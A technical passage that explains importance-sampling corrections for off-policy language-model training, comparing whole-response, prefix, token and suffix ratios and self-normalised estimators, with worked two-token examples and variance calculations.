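# Importance weights for language-model fine-tuning data: whole-response and per-decision corrections for policy mismatch

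## Fine-tuning data from a different model, and how reweighting corrects for it

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Developers first train it on a large body of general text, then fine-tune it by adjusting its parameters on a smaller set of prompts and responses so that it answers questions or solves problems better. Often those responses come from another model, from people, or from an earlier version of the model being trained. The data then contain some responses more often, and others less often, than the model being trained would write them.

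Importance weighting is the standard statistical remedy. Each response gets a weight equal to its probability under the model of interest divided by its probability under the source model, so responses the source produced too rarely count for more. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) applied the method to reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards for its actions. For language models, the weight can cover the whole response or only part of it, and that choice determines both what the weight corrects and how noisy the result is.

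### Text generation as a series of decisions

In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each state. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set out how text generation fits this scheme. The state at position t, written s_t, is the prompt x together with the tokens generated so far. The action is the next token, y_t. Appending y_t to s_t gives the next state with certainty, and a special end token closes the response y = (y_1, …, y_T), which classical reinforcement learning would call a trajectory. The policy π is the language model itself, and the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities:

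π(y | x) = π(y_1 | s_1) × π(y_2 | s_2) × … × π(y_T | s_T)

The reward R(x, y) usually comes only at the last token. For a mathematics problem, a checker might compare the final answer with the known answer and return 1 or 0, while every earlier token gets zero reward. A solution of several thousand tokens therefore yields a single number, which the training algorithm must use to determine which tokens deserve credit.

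The action value Q^π(s_t, y_t) is the expected reward if the response continues with token y_t and policy π then generates the rest. The advantage A^π(s_t, y_t) is this action value minus the average action value of tokens sampled from π at s_t. It is positive when y_t does better than that average.

Off-policy data are responses generated by a behaviour policy β that differs from the target policy π, the model that someone wants to score or train. When β and π are the same, the data are on-policy and a plain average is enough.

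### A two-token example

Suppose every response has two tokens, each either *a* or *b*. The behaviour policy β gives each token probability 0.5, whatever came before. The target policy π picks *a* as the first token with probability 0.8, and then repeats the first token with probability 0.8. The reward is 1 if the second token is *a*, and 0 otherwise.

| Response | Probability under β | Probability under π | π divided by β | Reward |
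|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.25 | 0.64 | 2.56 | 1 |
| ab | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0 |
| ba | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 1 |
| bb | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0 |

The true score, or expected reward, is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for β and 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 for π. Averaging the rewards of β's responses, without reweighting, estimates β's score rather than π's, however many responses are collected.

Action values also differ between the two policies. If π writes the second token, opening with a has value 0.8 and opening with b has value 0.2. The average over π's choices is 0.68, so the advantages are +0.12 and −0.48. If β writes the second token, both openings have value 0.5 and both advantages are zero. In unweighted data from β, the first token would therefore appear not to matter. *COPC* (2026), which proposes a training method for stale data, raises the same problem for real systems, where a token can have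 a suitable weight while its advantage still depends on continuations from the old policy.

### Where the mismatch comes from

The simplest case is fine-tuning on text written by a teacher model or by people. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of given responses, token by token, and *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) derives its loss from distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher's token probabilities. Distillation minimises the KL divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between teacher and student at each position in the teacher's text. The teacher's log-probability of the token it sampled, minus the student's, is an unbiased estimate of that divergence. The teacher's term does not depend on the student's parameters, so it can be dropped, leaving −log π(y_t | s_t). Summed over the response, this is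 the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's text is therefore a form of off-policy distillation. In the experiments of *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), the on-policy and off-policy versions differ only in which model generates the training responses.

Policy mismatch does harm mainly through the prefixes, the text that precedes each token. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) explains that fine-tuning on reference responses conditions every prediction on earlier tokens from the data, whereas a model in use conditions on tokens it generated itself. This gap remains even with a well-matched teacher. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) add that small early differences change the prefixes and then compound, which matters most for long reasoning with false starts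 and corrections. Human text presents a further difficulty because nobody recorded the probability with which a person wrote a sentence. When the behaviour policy is unavailable, Zhang and colleagues use proxy models in its place.

Stale rollouts are the second source. A rollout is a response that the model generates for training during reinforcement learning. Large systems often run generation and training at the same time on separate hardware, and copy the new parameters across only periodically. Staleness is the number of training updates between the model that generated the data and the model being trained. It can arise without deliberate reuse of old data. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that training continues while a response is being generated and while the finished response waits to be used. The same paper describes a system, AReaL, in which different segments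 of one response may come from different versions of the model, so β changes partway through. A synchronous system can also produce stale data if it splits one large batch of rollouts into several updates, because the model has already changed by the second update.

Training-inference mismatch is less obvious because it arises even with identical parameters. Many systems use one piece of software, the inference engine, to generate text quickly and another, the training engine, to compute gradients. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trace the gap between the two engines' token probabilities to differences in low-level code, order of additions and numerical precision. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a rounding difference can change which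 sub-networks are chosen and so affect all later layers. Even a fully synchronous pipeline can therefore be slightly off-policy, as *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Some systems deliberately generate text at lower precision to save time, which widens the gap.

Staleness and engine mismatch usually occur together, and the token probabilities alone do not show how much each contributes. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate them with one extra calculation: the training engine evaluates the sampled token at the old parameters that generated it. Writing π_old for that intermediate policy,

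log π − log β = (log π − log π_old) + (log π_old − log β)

The first bracket is the effect of parameter updates and the second is the effect of the engines, and the split is exact. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the engine term stayed roughly constant during training while the update term grew, and a correction that kept training stable against one could fail against the other. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, use the same split but caution that the engine term cannot be uniquely divided into software, hardware and routing effects without measuring further intermediate distributions. The split also matters for clipping, a common way to limit how far an update can push a token's probability. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) argues that ordinary clipping, designed for drift over successive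 updates, cannot deal with noise from the engines.

### The identity behind the weights

Let f(y) be any quantity that depends on the response. For a fixed prompt,

E_π[f] = Σ_y π(y | x) f(y)

= Σ_y β(y | x) × [π(y | x) / β(y | x)] × f(y)

= E_β[(π/β) f]

The second line only multiplies and divides by β(y | x). The left side is an average over responses from π, which we don't have, and the right side is an average over responses from β. With f equal to the reward in the two-token example, the right side is 0.25 × 2.56 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.68, which is π's true score. The equality holds for averages over all possible responses, so an estimate from a handful of them can still be far off.

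Calculating the ratio takes less information than one might expect. Consider a model that uses tools, so that search results or program output appear between its own tokens. The probability of the full exchange is the probability of the prompt, times the model's token probabilities, times the probabilities of whatever the tools return. Prompt and tool probabilities are the same under π and β, and they cancel in the division. What is left is the whole-response ratio

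w = ρ_1 × ρ_2 × … × ρ_T, where ρ_t = π(y_t | s_t) / β(y_t | s_t) is the token ratio.

Computing the weights doesn't require knowing how likely a search engine was to return a given page, because that probability cancels out of the ratio. The cancellation assumes that both policies face the same prompts and the same tools. The weights don't correct for the change if users start asking harder questions or the search engine changes.

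The numerator comes from running π once over the finished response, which Han and Hu note is typically much faster than generating one. The denominator has to come from the engine that sampled the tokens. Many systems recompute it with the training engine instead, but Yang and colleagues show that the identity requires the recorded probabilities. Using them can make the ratios look more variable because the mismatch between the engines is no longer hidden. Li and colleagues list some less visible data errors. The engine may report probabilities from a distribution other than the one it sampled from. Converting a response to text and back can change its tokens. And if a system discards responses according to their reward, the remaining batch is no longer a sample from β, so π/β is no longer the right weight.

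### The support condition

The identity divides by β(y | x), so β must give positive probability to every response that π can produce, except those for which f is zero. Precup and colleagues imposed a stronger and simpler requirement, that the behaviour policy be "soft", meaning that it gives every action a non-zero probability in every state.

Weighting cannot correct for responses that β never produces. If β in the example always wrote b first and then picked either token with probability 0.5, the response aa, which accounts for 0.64 of π's score of 0.68, would never appear. The only rewarded response in the data would be ba, with weight 0.04 / 0.5 = 0.08, and the weighted average reward would converge to 0.04. The average weight would converge to 0.2 instead of 1, which reveals the problem here, but this check is much less reliable with long responses and small samples.

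Language models satisfy the support condition in exact arithmetic, because the softmax function gives every token a probability above zero. Common sampling settings break the condition. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p, and gives the rest exactly zero. In the extreme case, a teacher always emits its single most likely token. It can then produce only one response per prompt, so the condition fails for nearly everything else that π might write. Yang and colleagues turned truncation off in their experiments. They also describe an alternative, applying the sampler's list of permitted tokens to the training engine as well, which restores support but makes the target a truncated version of π.

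### Score, gradient and loss

The same ratio serves three purposes, each with different requirements. The first is estimating a score, where f is the reward and π is a finished model. The weights need to be calculated only once, and the estimate should be close to the true score.

The gradient measures how the score changes as π's parameters change. The standard policy-gradient formula takes f to be R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x), where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the parameters. For example, suppose p is π's probability of opening with a, currently 0.8, and training changes only p. The score is then 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, so its slope is 0.6. The derivative of log π is 1/p = 1.25 for responses that open with a and −1/(1 − p) = −5 for those that open with b. Weighting the two rewarded responses gives 0.25 × 2.56 × 1.25 − 0.25 × 0.16 × 5 = 0.6, which matches the slope. Each update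 changes π and therefore the weights. Han and Hu show that replacing the whole-response ratio with single-token ratios gives the gradient of a different objective, which approximates the true one when π is close to β.

Zhang and colleagues start from the same identity, with f equal to the fine-tuning loss, and treat the weights as fixed coefficients when they compute gradients. But this loss contains no reward, so unweighted fine-tuning on β's responses teaches π to imitate β. In the example, that would pull p from 0.8 down towards 0.5. With whole-response weights, the gradients of the four responses are −0.8, −0.2, +0.2 and +0.8, which sum to zero. On average the model would learn nothing, because it would in effect be imitating itself.

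Any direction in the gradient has to come from the choice of data. If we keep only the rewarded responses, aa and ba, the gradients sum to −0.6, so lowering the loss raises p, as following the policy gradient would. Zhang and colleagues' logic-puzzle data are similar, since a verifier had confirmed the final answer of each of roughly 100,000 responses. The goal is a model that performs well after training, so the weighted loss doesn't have to be an accurate estimate. Zhang and colleagues therefore clip their weights, and discount some of them, in ways that would bias an estimated score.

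## One weight for the whole response

The identity E_π[f] = E_β[(π/β) f] leads directly to an estimator of π's score. The procedure has four steps:

1. Let the behaviour policy β generate one response to each of n prompts, and record the probability of each response.
2. Obtain the reward R_i of each response.
3. Compute the probability of the same response under π, and divide it by the recorded probability to get the whole-response ratio w_i.
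4. Average the products of weight and reward: Ĵ = (1/n) Σ w_i R_i.

Statisticians call this ordinary importance sampling. It is unbiased: its expected value equals π's true score J(π). For one response to a fixed prompt, setting f to the reward in the identity gives E_β[wR] = E_π[R]. Averaging over prompts then gives J(π), provided, as Han and Hu point out, that the prompts come from the distribution of interest. Because expectation is linear, an average of n such terms has the same expected value as one term, so the estimate is unbiased for any n. The proof does not require π and β to be similar beyond the support condition.

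In the two-token example, the product wR is 2.56 for aa, 0.16 for ba, and zero for ab and bb. The four responses are equally likely under β and average to the true score of 0.68, but no single response gives anything close to that. The variance of one term is

(2.56² + 0.16²) / 4 − 0.68² = 1.18

Responses sampled from π earn a reward of 1 with probability 0.68, so the variance of their reward is 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.22. Averaging over n responses divides both variances by n. With 100 responses, the standard error is 0.11 for data from β and 0.05 for data from π. Matching the precision of 100 responses from π would take about 540 from β.

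Owen's (2018) lecture slides, *Monte Carlo*, give the identity E_β[w²R²] = E_π[wR²], which shows where the variance comes from. The variance is high when π often generates rewarded responses that have large weights. In the example, aa alone accounts for 1.638 of the total of 1.645.

Off-policy data can also give a better estimate than on-policy data. Owen shows that the best source for this estimator generates responses in proportion to π(y | x) × |R|. In the example, that source would generate only aa and ba, in a ratio of 16 to 1. Both would have wR = 0.68, so a single response would give the exact value. But building such a source requires already knowing the value being estimated, and fine-tuning data usually come from a model chosen for other reasons.

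### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Suppose β generates the batch aa, aa, ba, bb. The ordinary estimate is (2.56 + 2.56 + 0.16 + 0) / 4 = 1.32, although no response can earn more than 1. The batch happens to contain too many copies of aa, and its average weight is 1.48 instead of the expected 1. The self-normalised estimator, also called weighted importance sampling, divides by the total weight instead of by n:

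J̃ = Σ w_i R_i / Σ w_i

For this batch, the estimate is 5.28 / 5.92 = 0.89. Each reward is now multiplied by its share of the total weight. The shares are never negative and add up to 1, so the estimate lies between the lowest and highest rewards in the batch.

In *Weighted importance sampling for off-policy learning with linear function approximation* (2014), Mahmood, van Hasselt and Sutton illustrate the benefit of self-normalising with rewards that are nearly all the same. The ordinary estimate still fluctuates with the weights, while the self-normalised estimate hardly changes. Mahmood and colleagues also describe both estimators as least-squares fits. The ordinary estimate is the number v that minimises Σ (w_i R_i − v)², so it fits the weighted rewards. The self-normalised estimate minimises Σ w_i (R_i − v)², so it fits the rewards themselves and uses the weights only to set how much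 each squared error counts.

However, this estimate is biased, because the expected value of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the expected values. With a single response, the weight cancels (wR / w = R), so the estimate is just the observed reward and π has no effect on it. In the example, the estimate's expected value is 0.50 (β's score) with one or two responses and 0.54 with three.

The estimator is still consistent, because as n grows the average of w_i R_i converges to J(π) and the average of w_i converges to 1, so their ratio converges to J(π). The bias typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) explain in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, while the standard error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. Owen gives the large-sample variance as E_β[w²(R − J(π))²] / n, which is 0.26 / n in the example, compared with 1.18 / n for the ordinary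 estimator. At n = 100 the bias is about −0.004 and the standard error about 0.05, so the bias is no longer a practical concern.

*Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) provides a more realistic comparison. It uses logs of some ranked lists to estimate how well others would perform. For one weighting estimator with lists of 14 items, normalising the weights at each position raised the squared bias from 1.0 to 4.0 but cut the variance from 313.7 to 6.5. Their sum, the mean squared error, fell from 314.8 to 10.6.

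The ordinary estimator is sometimes a better choice than the self-normalised one. Self-normalisation has a stricter support requirement, because β must be able to produce every response that π can produce, including those with zero reward, whose weights belong in the denominator. With the ideal source described above, which produces only aa and ba, the ordinary estimator is exact, but the self-normalised one always returns 1. Rare events cause a similar problem. *Structured Neural SDEs for Functional Calibration* (2026), which simulates random paths, mainly uses the ordinary estimator for rare-event probabilities. In that setting, paths that miss the event can have large weights, which add noise to the denominator and contribute nothing to the numerator.

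Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, instead propose subtracting a constant baseline b from every reward, weighting the differences, and adding b back.

Ĵ_b = b + (1/n) Σ w_i (R_i − b)

This estimator is unbiased for any fixed b, because the expected weight is 1. Jeunen and Gupta prove that, for bounded weights and large n, self-normalisation behaves like this estimator with b set to J(π). The best value of b is Cov(w, wR) / Var(w), which generally differs from J(π). In the two-token example the best baseline is 1.14, and it lowers the variance from 0.26 / n to 0.09 / n. In practice the best baseline must be estimated from the data, which brings back a bias of order 1/n unless separate parts of the data are used to choose b and calculate the score. Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalisation a convenient default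 for very small samples.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size expresses how uneven a set of weights is:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

Owen derives n_eff by treating the weights as fixed numbers and the rewards as independent, each with variance σ². The variance of the weighted average is then σ² Σ w_i² / (Σ w_i)². An unweighted average of m rewards has variance σ² / m, and setting the two equal gives m = n_eff. n_eff equals n when all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest combined.

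For the batch aa, aa, ba, bb, the weights sum to 5.92 and their squares sum to 13.54, so n_eff = 35.05 / 13.54 = 2.59. The four responses are therefore equivalent to about two and a half responses from π. The same formula applies to gradients. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), which proposes a method for reinforcement learning on stale rollouts, uses it to describe how many responses in a training batch effectively contribute to an update.

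Much lower effective sample sizes occur in practice. Owen estimates the probability that a software project of ten tasks takes more than 70 days by simulating projects with slower tasks and reweighting them. In the first attempt, 10,000 simulated projects had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one of them carried 43% of the total weight. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluates stroke treatment policies that a reinforcement learning algorithm derived from a patient registry. In one analysis, 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of 93.6, or 0.21%, and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. The study cites 10% as a common minimum for a reliable estimate. Long responses make the same problem more likely for language models, because each additional token multiplies the weight by another ratio.

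A low value is a good reason for distrust, but a high value proves little. Compare two batches of four from the example:

| Batch | Average weight | Ordinary estimate | Self-normalised estimate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa, aa, ba, bb | 1.48 | 1.32 | 0.89 | 2.59 |
| ab, ba, ba, bb | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 2.94 |

The true score is 0.68, so the second batch gives the worse self-normalised estimate despite its higher effective sample size. It contains no aa, the most likely response under π, and the formula uses only the weights that appear in the batch. About 32% of all batches of four lack aa. The average weight is a useful second check here because it should be near 1 but is only 0.40.

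Elvira and colleagues trace the formula to a 1992 technical report by the statistician Augustine Kong and criticise the approximations behind it. The formula is meant to estimate how many responses from π would give the same accuracy. Its derivation ignores the bias of the self-normalised estimator and drops a term that links weights to rewards, which leaves a formula that needs only the weights. The result always lies between 1 and n, even when the estimator has infinite variance or is more accurate than n samples from π would be. It also doesn't depend on which reward is being averaged.

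In the example, when n is large, the formula gives 100 responses from β the same value as 54 from π. Based on the actual variances, they are equivalent to about 18 with the ordinary estimator, 83 with the self-normalised one, and 250 with the best baseline. The gap is larger in Owen's software project. After an improved choice of which tasks to slow down, 200,000 simulations had an effective sample size of 7,470 and estimated the probability as 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with a standard error of about 1% of that estimate. In 7,470 direct simulations, the event would most likely not have happened at all.

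### Computing the weights

Scoring a finished response is faster than generating one because only generation is sequential. A model needs 2,000 decoding steps to write 2,000 tokens, but a single forward pass (one run of the network over the text) gives all their probabilities in parallel, as Han and Hu explain. If β's probabilities were recorded, computing each weight takes one pass through π. Evaluating ten candidate models on the same data takes ten passes per response and requires no new text or rewards.

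Multiplying the probabilities directly would fail. If each of 2,000 tokens has probability 0.5, the response has probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰², far below the smallest positive number that standard double-precision arithmetic can represent. Numerator and denominator would both round to zero. Programs therefore add logarithms:

log w = Σ_t [log π(y_t | s_t) − log β(y_t | s_t)]

If the response has log-probability −1384.0 under π and −1386.3 under β, then log w is 2.3 and w is about 10. For other responses, w can still be too large to represent. With the self-normalised estimator, a program can subtract the batch's largest log-weight from every log-weight before exponentiating. This multiplies every weight by the same constant, which cancels between the estimator's numerator and denominator and also in the effective sample size. Subtracting a constant does not work for the ordinary estimator,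 because it depends on the absolute size of the weights.

Using logarithms doesn't correct errors in the token probabilities. A consistent error of 0.001 in each token's log-ratio adds up to 2 over 2,000 tokens, which changes the weight by a factor of about 7.

### A test on random decision problems

Precup and colleagues compared these estimators with several alternatives on 100 random decision problems. Each problem had 100 ordinary states and one terminal state that ended the episode. An episode corresponds to a response. Each ordinary state had two actions, and each action led to one of four randomly selected states with random probabilities. Rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1. The target policy took the first action with probability 0.8 and the second with 0.2.

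Two behaviour policies supplied the data. One chose the two actions equally often, and the other reversed the target policy's preferences, taking the first action with probability 0.2. The task was to estimate the target policy's action values for all 200 state-action pairs. Precup and colleagues measured the mean squared error over up to 1,000 episodes, leaving out pairs that had not yet occurred.

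Besides the ordinary and self-normalised estimators, the comparison included a per-decision estimator, which weights each reward only by the ratios of the actions that came before it, and a self-normalised version of that. It also included tree backup, which does not use the behaviour policy's probabilities. At each step, tree backup follows the recorded action, uses current value estimates for the actions not taken, and combines the two using the target policy's probabilities.

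| Estimator | Result |
|---|---|
| Tree backup | Lowest error in the medium and long run with both behaviour policies |
| Self-normalised, whole episode | Much better than the ordinary estimator, and slightly ahead of tree backup when there were few episodes |
| Per-decision | Relatively efficient in the long run with equal action probabilities, slow with reversed preferences |
| Self-normalised per-decision | Fairly poor with both behaviour policies, but better than plain per-decision with reversed preferences |
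| Ordinary, whole episode | Generally slow, with high variance |

The advantage of self-normalisation over the ordinary estimator should carry over to language models, because it comes from the weights, not the type of task. The success of tree backup is harder to transfer because it relied on a table of 200 values and on states that recurred across episodes. Two long responses to the same prompt soon diverge and then rarely share a state again, so a language model would need to learn an estimate of the values instead of using a table.

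Precup and colleagues were surprised by the weak result for the self-normalised per-decision estimator, but their formula may explain it. It divides the weighted rewards from all steps by the sum of the weights over all steps. If β and π are identical and every episode has ten steps with a reward of 1 at each, then all the weights are 1 and M episodes give 10M / 10M = 1, although the true value is 10. The printed formula converges to the average reward per step, not the total reward, which contradicts the paper's statement that the estimator is consistent. If the experiment used the same formula, this error would explain at least part of the poor performance.

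## A separate weight for each token: prefix, token and suffix ratios

The per-decision estimator of Precup and colleagues weights each reward by the product of the token ratios up to that reward. Leaving out the later ratios doesn't change the estimate's expected value, because their product has an expected value of 1 under β, given any text so far.

### Why future ratios average 1

Fix the prompt and the first t tokens, and let β write the rest. The suffix ratio ρ_t+1:T is the product of the token ratios after token t. Its expected value is a sum over all possible continuations c:

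E_β[ρ_t+1:T | s_t, y_t] = Σ_c β(c | s_t, y_t) × [π(c | s_t, y_t) / β(c | s_t, y_t)]

= Σ_c π(c | s_t, y_t) = 1

β cancels, and what remains is the total probability that π gives to all continuations. Responses of different lengths cause no difficulty, since a finished response has only the empty continuation, with ratio 1.

In the two-token example, suppose the first token β samples is a. The second token's ratio is then 1.6 for a and 0.4 for b, and β samples each half the time, so the average ratio is 1. If the first token is b, the two values swap and the average is still 1.

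In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2020) express the same fact by calling the likelihood ratio a martingale. This means that after t tokens, the expected final value of the whole-response ratio is its current value, ρ_1:t.

The proof needs the support condition. Without it, the average falls below 1. Suppose that at every position, β's sampler excludes tokens that together have 1% probability under π. The suffix ratio over the next 100 tokens then averages 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

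The average is 1 only when we condition on the past alone. Among responses that start with *a* and go on to earn the reward, the second ratio is always 1.6. Later ratios can therefore be correlated with the outcome, and they matter whenever the outcome is not yet determined.

### Weighting each reward by its own prefix

Suppose a response earns rewards r_1, …, r_T along the way, where r_t depends only on the text up to token t. The whole-response estimator multiplies every one of them by w. For a single reward, that product splits into

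w r_t = ρ_1:t × r_t × ρ_t+1:T

Once β has written token t, the first two factors are known and the third averages 1. Hence E_β[w r_t] = E_β[ρ_1:t r_t], and adding up the positions gives the per-decision estimate from one response:

ρ_1:1 r_1 + ρ_1:2 r_2 + … + ρ_1:T r_T

The per-decision estimator's expected value is π's true score. Precup and colleagues prove this for Markov decision processes, in which the future depends on the past only through the current state. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill point out that neither this estimator nor the whole-response one needs that assumption.

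Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, write the same estimator as a recursion that runs backwards from the end of the response. Without discounting, it reads

V_t = ρ_t × (r_t + V_t+1), with V_T+1 = 0

For three tokens this expands to ρ_1 r_1 + ρ_1 ρ_2 r_2 + ρ_1 ρ_2 ρ_3 r_3. Each token ratio multiplies only the reward at its own position and all later rewards. Computing the prefix and suffix ratios takes little compute. A running sum of the log-ratios gives the logarithm of every prefix ratio, and subtracting each running sum from the total gives the logarithm of every suffix ratio.

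Jiang and Li also give a self-normalised version that avoids the fault in Precup and colleagues' printed formula. It divides each prefix ratio by the average prefix ratio at the same position across the dataset, then sums over positions. With identical policies and ten rewards of 1 per episode, it correctly gives 10. Citing earlier work, Jiang and Li describe it as the most practical point estimator in the importance-sampling family.

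### Action values and the suffix ratio

Precup and colleagues estimate action values rather than a single score. To estimate the value of action a in state s, they average the weighted rewards that follow a over the M episodes in which a occurs in s. The product of ratios in each weight starts with the action after a. It omits the ratio for a because an action value is the expected reward given that a has been taken, so the probability that either policy would choose a is irrelevant.

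For a response with one reward R at the end, the corresponding identity is

Q^π(s_t, y_t) = E_β[ρ_t+1:T R | s_t, y_t]

This is where suffix ratios come from. The two-token example confirms it for the first token:

| Opening | Second token | Suffix ratio | Reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 1.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| a | b | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| b | a | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| b | b | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

β writes each second token half the time, so the products average 0.8 after a and 0.2 after b, the action values under π. Without the weights, both averages would be 0.5, as under β. Multiplying by the first token's ratio as well would give 1.28 and 0.08. The first of these is impossible as an action value, since no response can earn more than 1.

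When rewards also arrive before the end of the response, a reward at a position k after token t gets the weight ρ_t+1:k, and a reward that token t earns immediately gets the weight 1.

For text, M is usually 1 beyond the first few dozen tokens, because long responses rarely share a state. The suffix-weighted reward is still an unbiased estimate of the token's action value, but it is based on a single draw. For an opening a in the example, the estimate is either 1.6 or 0, while the action value is 0.8.

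### One name for three ratios

The term "per-decision" is now used for prefix ratios, suffix ratios and single-token ratios. *Conditional Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Learning* (Rowland, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) uses it in the original sense, for a prefix ratio on each reward. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also uses it for the prefix ratio, but applies that ratio to gradient terms instead of rewards. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who weight the tokens of supervised data, credit Precup and colleagues with suffix ratios "for each decision". That description fits the action-value estimator when the reward comes at the end. Elsewhere in the same paper, Zhang, Xu and colleagues use "per-decision ratios" for the ratios of single tokens.

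The three ratios can differ greatly even in a tiny example. For the second token of ab, the prefix ratio is 0.64, the token ratio is 0.4 and the suffix ratio is 1. Because the name alone doesn't establish which ratio an author means, readers need a formula or a line of code to tell.

### What each factor corrects

For any position t, the whole-response ratio splits exactly into three factors:

w = ρ_1:t−1 × ρ_t × ρ_t+1:T

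Each factor replaces β with π in one part of the response. In the table, g is any function of the quantities in its brackets.

| Factor | What it corrects | Identity |
|---|---|---|
| ρ_1:t−1 | How often each history occurs | E_β[ρ_1:t−1 g(s_t)] = E_π[g(s_t)] |
| ρ_t | The choice of token in that history | E_β[ρ_t g(s_t, y_t) \| s_t] = E_π[g(s_t, y_t) \| s_t] |
| ρ_t+1:T | The outcome after that token | E_β[ρ_t+1:T R \| s_t, y_t] = Q^π(s_t, y_t) |

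If the weight omits a token's ratio, the estimate scores a policy that chooses that token as β does. In the example, weighting the rewards by ρ_1 alone gives (1.6 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.5, the score of a policy that chooses the first token as π does and the second as β does. Weighting by ρ_2 alone also gives 0.5, the score of a policy that chooses the first token as β does and the second as π does. Only the product of the two ratios gives π's score of 0.68. Most of π's advantage over β comes from being likely to choose a and then likely to repeat it, so correcting only one token leaves the estimate at β's score of 0.5.

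The history factor is the easiest to overlook because it does not appear in a token's own ratio. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) shows this with a two-token example. The first token is either c or b, and after c both policies always generate h, so the token ratio of h is exactly 1 however rarely π generates c. If β generates c 50% of the time and π generates it 1% of the time, the prefix ratio at h is 0.02. A method that uses only the token ratio gives h full weight, even though π would rarely generate the c that precedes it.

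Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026) conclude in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* that a token should have little influence on the update when the ratio for the tokens before it is very small, even if the token's own ratio looks normal. This is because the current policy is unlikely to produce the earlier text.

### When a shorter weight reduces the noise

If the only reward comes at the end, every r_t before the last is zero and the per-decision estimate is ρ_1:T r_T, which is wR. The two estimates are then equal for every response, so the estimators have the same average and variance. The self-normalised versions are also equal, provided that every response is padded to the same length and the reward is at the last position. A mathematics problem with a checker for the final answer has this structure, so the per-decision estimator offers no improvement for scoring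 a model on such problems.

Rewards during the response change this. Add to the example a reward of 1 whenever the first token is a. Its expected value under π is 0.8, and both weights estimate that correctly:

- With the prefix ratio, the product is 1.6 after an opening a and 0 after an opening b. Its variance is 1.6² / 2 − 0.8² = 0.64.
- With the whole-response ratio, the product is 2.56 for aa, 0.64 for ab and 0 otherwise. Its variance is (2.56² + 0.64²) / 4 − 0.8² = 1.10.

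The second token cannot affect a reward for the first, so its ratio only adds noise. If we estimate the sum of this reward and the original one, the variance is 2.78 with prefix ratios and 4.47 with the whole-response ratio.

Rowland and colleagues prove that the variance of a single reward's term can never rise when the prefix ratio replaces the whole-response ratio. The per-decision term ρ_1:t r_t is the conditional expectation of w r_t given the text up to t and the reward. The law of total variance says that a random variable's variance equals the variance of its conditional expectation plus the average variance that remains around it:

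Var(w r_t) = Var(ρ_1:t r_t) + E_β[(ρ_1:t r_t)² × Var(ρ_t+1:T | s_t, y_t)]

The last term is zero or positive. In the example, the second token's ratio has a variance of 0.36 after either opening, so the last term is 0.5 × 1.6² × 0.36 = 0.46, which is the difference between 0.64 and 1.10.

Training offers another use for the shorter weight, even with a single reward at the end, because the policy gradient is a sum of separate terms, one for each token. Lei and colleagues and Zhang, Ye and colleagues both derive its off-policy form:

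∇J(π) = Σ_t E_β[ρ_1:t × A^π(s_t, y_t) × ∇ log π(y_t | s_t)]

Every term after the prefix ratio depends only on the text up to token t. The advantage A^π already averages over what π would write next, so no outcome needs correcting and the suffix ratio can be dropped.

For the probability p of opening with a, the advantages under π are 0.12 for a and −0.48 for b, and the derivatives of log π are 1.25 and −5. The formula gives

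0.5 × 1.6 × 0.12 × 1.25 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.48 × 5 = 0.12 + 0.48 = 0.6

which is the true slope. The variance from one response is 0.13. Using the whole-response ratio with the same advantages also gives 0.6 on average, but with a variance of 0.31.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues estimate how much the prefix ratio reduces variance at different positions. If the token ratios are independent and the two policies are close, with a similar mismatch everywhere, the variance of the whole-response ratio is about T/t times that of the prefix ratio, where T is the length of the response and t is the token's position. For a response of 2,000 tokens, the factor is about 20 at token 100 and 2 at token 1,000. At the last token, the prefix ratio has no advantage.

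All this depends on having the advantage under π. If we put the observed reward in its place and keep the prefix ratio, the first token's gradient becomes

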